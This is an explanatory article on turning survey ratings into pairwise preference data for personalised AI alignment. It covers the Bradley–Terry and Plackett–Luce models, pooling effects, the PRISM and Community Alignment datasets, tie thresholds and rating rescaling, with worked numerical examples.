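# Building pairwise preference datasets from survey ratings for personalised AI alignment

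## Preference models and the feedback they learn from

A preference model is software that predicts which of two responses a person will prefer. The responses are usually answers from a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) to the same prompt, which is the question or instruction a user types. Developers use preference models to shape a chatbot's behaviour after it has learned to produce fluent text, such as how long its answers are, how cautious it is with medical questions, and how it handles a user who wants to argue about abortion. Making AI systems behave as people want is called alignment, and the best-known method for it is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

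In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) divide RLHF into three stages. The developer first trains the language model to imitate good answers that people wrote, then fits a preference model to people's judgments of model-written answers, and finally adjusts the language model to produce answers the preference model scores highly. The second stage is needed because many requests have no correct answer to check against. A program can't mark a condolence letter or advice on whether to leave a church the way it can mark arithmetic. People can still judge such answers, and Lambert points out in a textbook also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that they find judging far easier than writing. These judgments are relative, so a model can learn from a comparison of two wrong answers if one is less wrong than the other.

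### Pairs and ratings

A rating is a number that a participant gives to one response, on a scale such as 1 to 100. A pair is two responses to the same prompt, with a label for the one the participant prefers. Suppose a participant asks a chatbot whether euthanasia should be legal, reads two answers, and rates them 82 and 47. Those ratings imply one pair, which records that the participant prefers the first answer but omits the 35-point gap. A preference triplet consists of the prompt, the preferred response and the dispreferred response, and most of the training methods below take their data in that form.

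Ratings can be cheaper and easier to give than comparisons, according to *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026). Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of a course based on the textbook that almost everyone still trains on pairs and keeps any ratings separately. In some early work at the AI company Anthropic, people compared two answers on an eight-point scale, from a strong preference for one to a strong preference for the other. Before training, the researchers kept only which answer each person preferred and discarded the strength of preference they had asked for.

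Preference models learn from comparisons partly because people use rating scales differently. A 70 can be high praise from one participant and lukewarm from another, whereas "I prefer this one" is hard to misread. Coarse scales also hide preferences, because two answers that both get four stars look identical however much the participant prefers one of them. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (2025) found that when each user's thresholds between star ratings are unknown, producing a fine-grained ranking takes far fewer comparisons than ratings. That result covers scales with a few fixed steps, so it applies less clearly to a slider with a hundred positions. Comparisons are also mathematically convenient, because the standard formula for learning preferences takes them as input.

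### From scores to probabilities

That formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response *a* a score r(a), and turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one response to the other:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

If r(a) = 1.5 and r(b) = 0.5, the difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the probability that a person prefers *a* is 1/1.37, or about 73%. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of zero gives 50%. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the probability, because the formula uses only the difference. A score therefore has no meaning on its own, and a response that scores 1.5 may be excellent or merely better than a terrible one.

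These scores are not ratings on the 1-to-100 scale. Putting the ratings 82 and 47 straight into the formula would give a probability of preference indistinguishable from 100%, which is far more certainty than a participant's slider ratings justify.

A reward model is a preference model that scores each response. Developers typically build one by replacing the last layer of a language model with a layer that outputs a single number. They then train the whole model to maximise the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives to people's choices. In the example above, the training penalty is 0.31 (−ln 0.73) if the participant chose *a* and 1.31 (−ln 0.27) if they chose *b*, so less probable choices change the scores more.

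Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on preference triplets, without a separate reward model. In place of r(a), it uses a constant times the logarithm of a ratio: the response's probability under the model being trained, divided by its probability under the model at the start of training. Training widens the gap between the preferred and dispreferred responses on this measure. Liu and colleagues explain that DPO removes a stage of the pipeline but keeps its assumptions, including the assumption that one score per response can account for people's choices.

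### One model for everyone

A pooled preference model is fitted to everyone's pairs together and makes the same prediction for everyone. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that pooling assumes annotators (the people who give the labels) are interchangeable and that, when two of them conflict, each is giving a noisy reading of the same underlying truth.

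A pooled model can't distinguish firm disagreement from shared indecision. Suppose 100 participants compare the same two answers about immigration, and 60 prefer *a* while 40 prefer *b*. The best-fitting pooled model sets the score difference at ln(60/40), about 0.41, which gives *a* a 60% chance of winning. It would reach the same scores if all 100 participants were undecided and each leaned slightly towards *a*. If the model has to name a winner, it always names *a*, which is wrong for the 40 people who prefer *b*. Some developers go further and take a majority vote before training, so the data records the 60 to 40 split as a unanimous preference for *a*.

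With three or more responses, pooling also implicitly settles disagreements by a voting rule called the Borda count. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to pooled pairs ranks responses by this count, which is the average share of people who prefer a response to each of the alternatives. The proof assumes plentiful data, evenly spread comparisons and a model that can give each response any score.

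Suppose 100 participants rank three answers on euthanasia: one in favour, one against, and one that lays out both sides. Of these participants, 55 rank the favourable answer first, the balanced one second and the hostile one last. The other 45 rank the balanced answer first, the hostile one second and the favourable one last. The favourable answer beats each rival by 55 to 45, so its Borda count is 55%. The balanced answer wins 45% of comparisons with the favourable answer and 100% with the hostile one, so its Borda count is the average, 72.5%. The pooled model therefore scores the balanced answer highest, although a majority prefers the favourable one. For a chatbot that gives everyone the same reply, that may well be right. Halpern and colleagues also report the classic complaint that the Borda rule can favour bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

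Pooling can do more damage when the stakes are unequal. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' preferences. Most customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Most users benefit slightly, but poorer students lose information they depend on. Income here is "hidden context", the paper's term for anything that affects people's judgments but is not given to the model as input. The annotator's identity is also hidden context.

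### Adding the participant's identity

Some methods let annotators differ only in reliability. They multiply the score difference in the Bradley–Terry formula by a number for each annotator. If one response scores 1 point higher than another, an annotator whose number is 1 has a 73% probability of picking it, and an annotator whose number is 3 has a 95% probability. As long as the number is positive, these methods assume that everyone agrees on which response is better and that some people are just worse at picking it. This assumption suits careless labelling but not topics like religion or abortion, where careful people reach opposite conclusions.

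To represent real disagreement, the score has to depend on the person. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) write the ordinary reward model as r(x, y), a score for response *y* to prompt *x*, and the personalised one as r(x, y, u), where *u* identifies the participant. A researcher can fit a separate model to each participant's pairs, or train one shared model that receives the participant's identifier along with the prompt. DPO can also be personalised. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained one language model with participant identifiers and another on the same pairs without them. In the immigration example, a model with identifiers could in principle predict all 100 participants correctly, while the pooled model can predict only 60.

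According to Dong and colleagues, the most that personalisation can add is the gap between a pooled model's accuracy and how consistently people repeat their own choices. If the pooled model is right 60% of the time and people repeat their choices 90% of the time, knowing who is choosing could add up to about 30 percentage points of accuracy. It can add very little when nearly everyone agrees or when people choose almost at random.

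Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, simulated 60 users whose tastes differed enough that at least two users gave opposite labels for 37% of distinct response pairs. A single scoring rule fitted to all the users predicted 52% of unseen choices, barely better than chance, while rules fitted to each user's own pairs predicted 91%. The same method found no reliable gain from fitting rules to individual users on two datasets from real people, perhaps because their tastes differ less or differ in ways the method cannot detect.

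Real participants also supply very little data. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) note that a personalised model often has only 5 to 15 pairs to learn from for each user. They add that a pair does not show why the participant chose as they did, a difficulty that more data only partly removes. Someone who prefers the shorter of two answers on gun control may share its politics or may just like short answers.

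### A person, a group or a population

Personalised alignment succeeds if the model predicts or produces what a particular person prefers. Developers can instead align a model to a group, a country or a pooled population. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that researchers often fail to distinguish these targets, and that success at one level is poor evidence of success at another.

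Their illustration uses two equally sized groups and a question with two options. In one group 80% of people choose the first option, and in the other 20% do. A model that predicts these figures the wrong way round is off by 60 percentage points for each group, but still correctly predicts 50% for the whole population. Similarly, a model that matches a country's split on abortion may be unable to predict which citizens are on which side. Accuracy about individuals doesn't guarantee an accurate picture of the public either, because the individuals may be an unrepresentative sample.

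The choice between aligning a model to everyone, a community or an individual is partly practical. In *CommunityBench*, Lin and Wei (2026) object that a single standard for everyone pushes minority norms aside, and that a model for each individual is expensive and has too little data to learn from. They propose communities as a middle ground because they think people within a community largely share values. How far that holds depends on the community. Wu and Bodhwani warn that people who share a demographic label can differ substantially. They would use such labels to define and audit a reference population, without assuming that its members share one viewpoint.

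If each pair identifies the participant it came from, researchers can choose whether to combine pairs by country, by religion or across the whole sample, provided each group contains enough people. They cannot work out which pairs came from the same person if the pairs were anonymous from the start.

### Two routes from a survey to pairs

Much of the preference data behind commercial chatbots comes from paid workers about whom the public knows little. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) criticises existing public datasets for relying on simple either-or choices, using small or skewed samples, and recording little about the annotators. Survey researchers have long dealt with these problems. They decide in advance whom to recruit so that they can later compare the sample with a census. They also record details such as each participant's age, religion, education and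 sometimes a statement of personal values, which help show whether disagreement follows group lines.

Surveys can also record how strongly people prefer one answer to another. A participant who rates two answers 90 and 10 expresses a stronger preference than one who rates them 52 and 50, but both yield the same pair. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) proved that no method that uses only comparisons can systematically find the model people like best, because comparisons cannot show whether correcting a fact in one answer matters more than improving the style of another. Collecting ratings preserves information about strength of preference that researchers cannot recover from a ranking, and they can still derive a ranking from the ratings.

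Researchers can build pairs from survey data by two routes. In the rating route, used for the PRISM dataset, participants rate responses from language models, and a researcher compares each participant's ratings of responses to the same prompt. Four rated responses can yield up to six pairs. The participant has read both responses in every pair, so the label reflects their own reaction to the text.

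The written-pair route starts with ordinary survey questions, which need not concern AI. Large international surveys ask people questions such as how important family, work and leisure are to them, and can reach nationally representative samples in dozens of countries. The answers are too short and too constrained by fixed options to train a chatbot directly. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), a dataset for aligning models with countries, therefore uses language models to write the missing text. For a respondent who rates family far above work, a language model might write a prompt about a promotion in a distant city, a preferred response that favours staying near ageing parents, and a dispreferred response that favours taking the job. The respondent never saw either response, so the label is an inference about what that person would prefer.

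## How the ratings are collected

A researcher can form a pair only if the same participant has rated at least two responses to the same prompt. If a participant gives 82 to an answer about abortion and 47 to an answer about lasagne, the gap may come from the topics, so it doesn't show which answer the participant prefers. The researcher also can't pair one participant's 82 with another's 47, because the two may use the scale differently. The survey therefore has to show each participant several responses to each prompt, and the dataset has to record who gave each rating and at what point in the conversation. A participant who rates *n* responses to a prompt provides up to n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so showing more responses produces more pairs but gives participants more to read.

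### The PRISM survey

Kirk and colleagues collected the PRISM data in November and December 2023. They recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, a website that matches participants with studies. Participants earned £9 an hour and took 70 minutes on average to fill in a survey and then talk to chatbots.

The survey recorded standard details about each participant, such as age, gender, education and country. Participants described their religion and ethnicity in their own words, because no fixed list suits people from so many places. They gave 137 different descriptions of religion. The researchers used GPT-4 to sort the descriptions into broad groups, then checked the results by hand after finding that it had labelled people who wrote "american" as white. Later comparisons of pairs across religions or ethnic groups rely on this sorting.

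Participants also wrote a few sentences about their values and a few more about how an AI model should behave. They then used sliders to rate how important various qualities are in a model. Most agreed that answers should be factual, well written and helpful, with average ratings between 86 and 89 out of 100. Ratings of whether a model should reflect the participant's own values averaged 54 and varied far more.

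These general statements poorly predicted what participants said after real conversations, when they rated how much each quality had influenced their choice of model. The correlation between the two sets of answers was 0.15 for factuality and 0.26 for values, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Some qualities may not have mattered in a given conversation, since someone who cares about safety may only have asked for a recipe. Whatever the reason, researchers can't safely infer from the survey profile which responses a person prefers.

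### Choosing a topic and rating the first responses

The researchers asked each participant to hold six conversations, two each of three types. In unguided conversations, participants could talk about anything. In values-guided conversations, they chose "something important to you or that represents your values", such as work, religion or family. In controversy-guided conversations, they chose a subject "where people would disagree in your community, culture or country".

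Without this guidance, many participants would have asked about topics such as recipes and travel, which offer less disagreement to learn from. The guidance moved conversations towards contested subjects. The 1,396 participants held 8,011 conversations: 3,113 unguided, 2,460 guided towards values and 2,438 guided towards controversy. Some participants lost count or had technical trouble, so the researchers also marked a subset of 6,669 conversations in which each person had the same number of each type.

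Participants wrote their own prompts, which makes the conversations more natural but harder to compare. Two people rarely rated the same responses to the same prompt. If one participant rated blunt answers higher and another rated gentle ones higher, they may have different tastes, or they may have asked about different topics, such as tax policy and a divorce.

For each opening prompt, the software drew four models at random from a pool of 21, including versions of GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. It dropped any model that failed or took more than 30 seconds, without replacing it, so some participants saw fewer than four responses, and the average was about 3.75. Across all their conversations, participants rated an average of about 14 of the 21 models.

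Participants rated each response by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The software recorded the position as a score from 1 to 100 but never displayed the number. Kirk and colleagues worried that a participant who remembered giving 70 to an earlier answer might start rating new answers against that number. The scores are spread fairly smoothly except for spikes at 1 and 100, from people pushing the slider all the way to one end, and at 50, from people leaving it where it started. Two scores of 50 could therefore mean that a participant found both answers middling or that they didn't rate either.

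### The lock-in after the first turn

The model with the highest score in the first turn answered for the rest of the conversation, and the software broke ties at random. In each later turn, participants rated two responses, both from that model. They had to continue for at least one turn after the first, and conversations averaged 3.4 turns.

A model can give two different answers to the same message because it picks each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Answers that differ only because of this randomness tend to be similar in style and content. Suppose a participant asks about euthanasia and gives the top score to a model that carefully lays out both sides. From then on, they will mostly compare one careful, two-sided answer with another. They won't see another answer from the model that argued for legalisation or the one that refused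 to discuss the subject.

In PRISM, the average score rises after the first turn, and the gap between the scores within a turn shrinks. A small gap is weak evidence of a preference, and a researcher who treats close scores as ties will lose many of the pairs from later turns. PRISM has 8,011 first turns and 19,161 later ones, but a first turn can yield up to six pairs and a later turn only one. Most of the possible pairs therefore come from first turns, as do most of the pairs that compare different models.

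The lock-in may also affect the first ratings, because participants continue talking to the model they score highest. Kirk and colleagues can't rule out that some people picked a "bad" model because they thought an offensive or controversial one would be more fun to talk to, or because they wanted to try to break its safety rules. A high score would then reflect interest in what the model would do next, rather than a belief that it gave the best answer.

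Researchers can avoid the lock-in by asking participants to do more work. For PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 of the original participants two years later and had them talk to four models side by side for the whole conversation. Participants chose which model to write to and how often, so the four conversations could diverge. After the opening prompt, they were therefore judging whole conversations, which are harder to turn into pairs of responses to the same prompt.

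### Why PRISM used ratings

Kirk and colleagues give three reasons for collecting ratings instead of asking participants to pick a winner. They thought a slider would encourage subjective reactions, which suited their decision not to give participants guidelines on what makes a good response. They wanted other researchers to be able to compare training on ratings with training on rankings. They also wanted to record how strongly people felt, which picking a winner can't show.

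Rating a response on a scale takes more thought than choosing between two responses, so the same person's ratings are noisier than their choices. Ratings are also harder to compare between people, but the pairs avoid this problem because each one comes from a single participant. Pairing doesn't remove the noise, so a careless movement of the slider can still reverse the order of two closely rated responses.

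The researchers write that, in hindsight, it might have been better to have participants rank the responses, or both rank and rate them, although that would have tired people more. They also suggest asking how much people would pay, since amounts of money mean roughly the same thing to everyone, unlike slider positions. In PRISM-X, participants picked their favourite response to the opening prompt, then ranked the four conversations, rated them from 0 to 100, and named the most they would hypothetically pay for a weekly subscription to each model. Researchers can then check whether someone's ratings and rankings agree before turning either into pairs.

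### Who and what PRISM leaves out

PRISM includes a wider range of people than most earlier datasets of this kind, but it is far from representative of the world's population. Participants had to be fluent in English, and 99% of the text is in English. About 65% of participants are white, and 48% live in the United States or the United Kingdom. The US and UK groups are large partly because the researchers wanted samples that matched each country's census on age, gender and ethnicity. The samples didn't match perfectly. After the researchers corrected for the skews they could measure, 243 people remained in the UK sample and 230 in the US sample.

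For other countries, the researchers ran separate studies so that places with many Prolific workers wouldn't dominate the sample. They could still recruit only people on the site, and every eligible worker in Africa, for example, lived in South Africa. These gaps in the sample matter for contested topics. PRISM has 762 non-religious participants and 487 Christians, but only 31 Muslims and 5 Hindus, too few to say much about how either group judges answers about religion.

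The responses in PRISM are also short. The researchers told the models to keep to about 50 words, to reduce participants' reading and to stop them favouring longer answers. The models often exceeded this limit, averaging 89 words, and longer responses still scored somewhat higher. A separate cap on length cut some responses off mid-sentence. A model trained on PRISM therefore learns from preferences between short answers, and those preferences may not carry over to the long answers that people often get from chatbots.

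Developers had already trained most of the 21 models on what to say and what to refuse, so participants could not show a preference for kinds of answer that none of the models gave.

### Why the candidate responses matter

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this last problem with two groups of users who tell a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. One group wants an answer that draws on their faith, and the other wants a secular one. If all the candidate responses are secular, the two groups' preference pairs may look the same. Recruiting additional religious participants wouldn't help, because they would see the same responses.

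The researchers, most of them at Meta, first measured how much people's preferences vary. They surveyed 15,000 people, with a nationally representative sample of 3,000 from each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 prompts from a pool of 60 everyday requests, such as asking for help with public speaking or a wedding toast, and chose the best of four responses. One was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 model. The researchers had selected the other three to span a value dimension, with one at each end and one in between.

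Most of the prompts used two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel drew from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from traditional values, such as religion, family ties and respect for authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress autonomy and tolerance. The researchers scored each choice as 0, 0.5 or 1 according to its place on the dimension, and averaged each person's scores. In all five countries, people's averages were spread widely around the middle. The results were similar across countries, so most of the variation was between people in the same country.

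Twenty-one recent models then answered the same prompts. An LLM judge, a language model prompted to compare responses, placed each answer on the two dimensions. In English, almost all the models' scores fell in the corner that combines secular-rational and self-expression values. Only 41% of people scored at least as high on both dimensions as the lowest-scoring models. In Hindi, some models' scores shifted towards traditional and survival values.

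The 41% figure counts people whose average choices fall within the models' range, so it doesn't mean that the other 59% dislike the models' answers. People chose the default Llama answer 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. The main analysis excludes these choices, which leaves few per person. About 14 of each participant's 20 prompts used the two dimensions, or roughly seven per dimension, and at the US rate fewer than three per dimension would remain. Averages of three choices vary a lot even when people choose at random, so some of the spread is probably noise. When the researchers included the default answers, people's scores moved towards self-expression but stayed balanced between traditional and secular-rational values.

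The evidence that the models are alike is stronger and more relevant to how to collect pairs. Zhang and colleagues had each model answer the same prompt four times, as a researcher might when preparing candidate responses. On average, only 15% of these sets contained at least one traditional answer, and 30% contained a survival answer. Raising the temperature didn't reliably help, because it makes a model's choice of words more random but can leave the answer just as secular.

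To remedy this, they ask one model to write all four responses at once and make them "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. The instruction doesn't name any values, but it raised the share of response sets with a traditional answer to 60% and the share with a survival answer to 53%.

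### Testing what a model can learn from the responses

Next, the researchers tested whether a model could learn these values from PRISM. They kept the participants' opening prompts but not their ratings. For each prompt, an LLM judge picked the response that best expressed a chosen value. The labels therefore represent the choices of a simulated user who always wants, for example, the most traditional answer. They did this with three sets of candidate responses: four ordinary answers from Llama 3.3, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and four deliberately varied answers from Llama 3.3.

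They tried four learning methods on two Llama models of different sizes:

- putting ten examples of preferred answers in the prompt
- training the model to imitate the preferred answers
- DPO, after that training
- reinforcement learning, also after that training, with the judge scoring the model's new answers

The same judge then compared each adapted model's answers with those of the original model. A win rate of 50% means that the adapted model expresses the value no more than the original does. The table gives the results for DPO on the smaller model.

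| Value to learn | Ordinary answers from one model | PRISM's original answers | Varied answers from one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

Across all four methods and both models, PRISM's original answers gave win rates between 49% and 65%. With varied answers, the three methods that involve training gave win rates between 55% and 96%. Putting examples in the prompt did less well, and the smaller model's win rate for survival values fell from 49% with PRISM's answers to 43% with varied ones.

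The likely reason is that when four answers express similar values, the most traditional is barely more traditional than the rest. The judge's choice then depends on small differences in wording, and where it found no difference, the researchers picked a winner at random. Such pairs contain few consistent patterns for the model to learn.

Win rates of 62% and 65% show that standard methods learn these values to some extent from PRISM's responses, so Zhang and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they conclude that the methods cannot. The comparison with PRISM is also not entirely fair, because its answers came from older models under a tight word limit, which left less room to express any values. The comparison between ordinary and varied answers from the same Llama model is cleaner and shows an even larger difference for traditional values, from 49% to 81%.

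The experiment shows that a dataset can include people with very different values and still contain little information about those differences. It does not show that PRISM's ratings are useless for personalisation, because the judge replaced the real participants and assessed responses against only one value at a time. Real participants may have disagreed about tone, length, refusals or how directly an answer took a side, and PRISM's responses vary in all of these ways.

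### A dataset with deliberately varied responses

In 2025, the researchers used their remedy to collect a dataset called Community Alignment. It contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries. In each turn, annotators chose the best of four responses and gave no ratings. In the first turn, three of the responses were deliberately varied and the fourth was Llama's default answer. In later turns, all four were varied, so the choices didn't narrow as they do in PRISM.

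| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment | Rates each response from 1 to 100 | Picks the best of four |
| Responses in the first turn | Up to four, from different models | Three varied and one default, all from Llama |
| Responses in later turns | Two from the top-rated model | Four varied, from Llama |
| People taking part | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Typical (median) number of turns judged per person | 19 | 67 |
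| Share in languages other than English | 1% | 66% |

Annotators wrote some of the prompts themselves, after reading the same guidance that PRISM used for values-guided conversations, and the researchers supplied the others. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. Because they chose among the same four answers to each prompt, their disagreements can't be due to having asked about different things. For 44% of comparisons, annotators also explained their choice in writing, which can help researchers tell whether they preferred an answer for its values or its length.

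The researchers told Llama to avoid politics, human rights and several other sensitive subjects when it wrote the shared prompts, so these prompts are less useful for studying the most contested topics. Disagreement about abortion or immigration is more likely to appear in the prompts that annotators wrote, which usually have only one judge each. The sample also excludes people who know no English, because annotators needed some to follow the instructions, even if they judged responses in Hindi or Portuguese. The full sample fell well short of the demographic targets, so the researchers also provide a subset of 2,215 people that balances age, gender and ethnicity.

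Varied responses show which of several quite different answers a person prefers, but an ordinary chatbot would rarely offer such a choice, and the pairs may be less informative about finer preferences between similar answers. The variety also depends on Llama, so any point of view it leaves out is missing, just as it would be from ordinary answers.

Picking a winner also produces fewer pairs than rating every response. Suppose a participant would rate four answers on euthanasia 90, 85, 40 and 10. These ratings give six pairs. If the participant picks only the best answer, a researcher gets three, each with the winner preferred to one of the others. The data don't show that the participant also liked the second answer, or that they liked it far more than the fourth.

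## Turning one person's ratings into pairs

Four ratings can give six pairs, but a researcher may not want to keep all six or to give them equal weight. The conversion itself is short:

1. Group the ratings so that each group contains one participant's scores for the responses to one message, at one turn of one conversation.
2. Remove any response that is blank.
3. Form every possible pair within the group.
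4. Subtract the lower rating from the higher one. If the difference exceeds the tie threshold, label the higher-rated response as preferred. If not, drop the pair or record a tie.
5. Save each pair with the conversation up to that point and the participant's ID.

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, followed these steps with PRISM to train language models on ratings from a panel that matches the US population. They compared scores only within a turn.

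After the first turn, a model can't judge replies without seeing the earlier conversation. For example, a participant might ask whether their country should admit more refugees, read four answers, and then write "But where would they live?" Sana and colleagues therefore keep all the participant's earlier messages but only one response to each, because keeping all four would produce a conversation that never happened. They keep the response the participant chose, or the highest-rated one if the data doesn't record a choice.

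Across all of PRISM, these steps would give roughly 61,000 pairs before removing ties, assuming that participants who saw fewer than four responses in the first turn saw three.

### Choosing a tie threshold

Sana and colleagues set the threshold at 0, so a one-point difference counts as a preference. They accepted that such small gaps may be noise but wanted as many pairs as possible. Ryan and colleagues were stricter when they built PersonalRewardBench, a benchmark for personalised preference models that draws partly on PRISM. They removed pairs in which the ratings differed by less than 10% of the scale, or about 10 points. After this and other filters, 16,705 PRISM pairs from 723 people remained, with a median of 22 per person.

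To see what the threshold does, suppose two participants, Ana and Ben, rate the same four answers to the question about refugees. Answer A argues for admitting more, B sets out both sides, C argues for admitting fewer, and D breaks off mid-sentence. Ana rates them 82, 74, 71 and 15. Ben ranks them in the same order but stays near the middle of the slider, rating them 60, 58, 57 and 45.

| | Ana | Ben |
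|---|---|---|
| Gap between A and B | 8 | 2 |
| Gap between A and C | 11 | 3 |
| Gap between A and D | 67 | 15 |
| Gap between B and C | 3 | 1 |
| Gap between B and D | 59 | 13 |
| Gap between C and D | 56 | 12 |
| Pairs left at a threshold of 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Pairs left at a threshold of 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Pairs left at a threshold of 10 | 4 | 3 |

At a threshold of 10, three of Ana's four pairs record only that she rated D lower than something else. Her fourth pair, A over C, is the only one left that concerns refugees. All three of Ben's pairs involve D, so his data contains nothing about his views on refugees.

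This problem could be common with contested topics. Someone who leans only slightly one way may give similar ratings to two competent answers that take opposite sides, while almost everyone gives a broken or irrelevant answer a very low rating. A high threshold removes noise, but it may also remove many of the pairs people disagree on and keep the ones they agree on.

The best threshold depends on how far the slider would move if the same person rated the same response again. If it would typically move by 10 points, Ana's 3-point preference for B over C means very little, but if it would move by only 1 or 2, a threshold of 10 discards good data. No threshold removes every bad pair, though. PRISM's sliders start at 50, so if Ana rated one response 72 and forgot to rate another, she would appear to prefer the first by 22 points.

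With a threshold of 10, Ana's A ties with B and B ties with C, yet she prefers A to C. This isn't necessarily a mistake, since two differences too small to matter can add up to one that does. But it means a researcher can't sort her answers into separate groups of tied answers.

Researchers also have to decide how to handle ties. If they drop a tie, the model can still score the two responses very differently. If they record it as a 50% chance of preferring each one, the model is trained to score them similarly. Recording the tie this way makes sense if Ana found A and B about equally good, but not if she preferred A and the slider was too imprecise to show it.

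### Pairs that share a rating

Ana's six pairs come from only four ratings, so they aren't independent evidence. Six independent comparisons could come out in 64 different ways, but there are only 24 ways to rank four responses. Fitting a model as if the pairs were independent will overstate the certainty of its estimates.

If Ana meant to give D a 95 but let go of the slider too early, that one mistake produces three wrong labels. Shared ratings can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose the model learns about Ana from two of the pairs involving D (the context pairs), and the researcher tests it on the third (the target pair). The model can get the third pair right because it has learned that D is bad, without having learned anything about Ana. Keeping all the pairs from a turn on the same side of the split prevents this.

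Splitting ratings into pairs also gives some turns far more influence than others. A typical PRISM participant had six conversations with about 20 turns in total. If the first turn of each conversation had four responses, those six turns would yield 36 pairs and the 14 later turns would yield 14. First turns would make up 30% of the turns but 72% of the pairs.

One remedy is to divide each pair's weight by the number of pairs from the same turn. Each of Ana's six pairs would then count for one sixth, so every turn would have the same total influence. Sana and colleagues instead divide by the participant's total number of pairs, which stops talkative participants from counting for more than quiet ones. But this doesn't change the balance within one person's data, where first turns would still have 72% of the weight.

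Weighting every turn equally may give first turns too little weight. Four ratings contain more information than two, and PRISM's first turns compare different models, whose answers vary more. A researcher might reasonably give a first turn more weight than a later one, though not six times as much.

Another option is to put all the pairs from a prompt in the same training step. The model then scores each of the four responses once and learns from all six comparisons together. If the pairs are shuffled among thousands of others, the model processes 12 responses instead of four, and training adjusts its score for D three separate times.

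### Fitting the whole ranking

Instead of splitting the ranking into pairs, a researcher can use the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to more than two responses. It models a ranking as a series of choices in which the participant picks the best of the four responses, then the best of the remaining three, then the better of the last two. At each step, the probability of picking a response is its exp(r) divided by the sum of exp(r) over the responses still available, where r is a response's score.

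Suppose a model gives A, B, C and D scores of 1.5, 1, 0.5 and −1. The probability of Ana's ranking is then:

- 49% that she picks A from all four
- 57% that she then picks B from the other three
- 82% that she then picks C over D

Multiplying these gives about 23%, compared with 4% if she ranked the answers at random. Multiplying the Bradley–Terry probabilities of her six pairs, using the same scores, gives 19%. This is lower than 23% because the calculation treats the pairs as separate choices, although several follow from the others.

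In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) note that OpenAI split rankings into pairs when it trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They prove that splitting rankings and using them whole both give estimates that approach the true scores as the data grows, but that with a lot of data the estimates from whole rankings vary less. Splitting rankings therefore wastes some information without systematically pushing the scores in the wrong direction.

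The proof assumes that people choose as the Plackett–Luce model describes, and that the score is a weighted sum of known features of the response. It is also of little use for small datasets. With limited data, the error bound that Zhu and colleagues could prove is worse for whole rankings than for pairs when there are many responses, though they think this is due to a loose proof of the bound rather than a real weakness of whole rankings.

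Whole rankings are also harder to use when some ratings are close. With pairs, a researcher who doubts Ana's 3-point preference for B over C can drop that pair and keep the other five. The standard Plackett–Luce formula needs a complete order, so it would treat B's narrow lead over C the same as C's much larger lead over D. Methods such as DPO normally take pairs, so using them unmodified also requires splitting the ranking.

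### Correcting for scale use

Forming pairs within one person's ratings is supposed to remove differences in how people use the scale, because only the order matters. A fixed threshold brings those differences back. Ana and Ben agree on the order of all four answers, but at a threshold of 10 Ana supplies a preference about refugees and Ben doesn't. Someone whose ratings all fell between 50 and 59 would supply no pairs. PersonalRewardBench also excludes people with fewer than five pairs, so it is more likely to leave out people who rate cautiously.

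The simplest correction is to rescale each person's ratings before applying the threshold, by subtracting their average rating and dividing the result by their standard deviation, which measures how widely their ratings spread. If we use only these four ratings to keep the arithmetic short, Ana's average is 60.5 and her standard deviation is 26.6, while Ben's are 55 and 5.9.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
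| Ana, rescaled | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.40 | −1.71 |
| Ben, rescaled | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.34 | −1.70 |

The two sets of ratings now look almost the same. A threshold of a quarter of a standard deviation would keep five pairs for each person and drop only B against C. Only the division affects which pairs are kept, because the subtraction lowers both ratings in a pair by the same amount.

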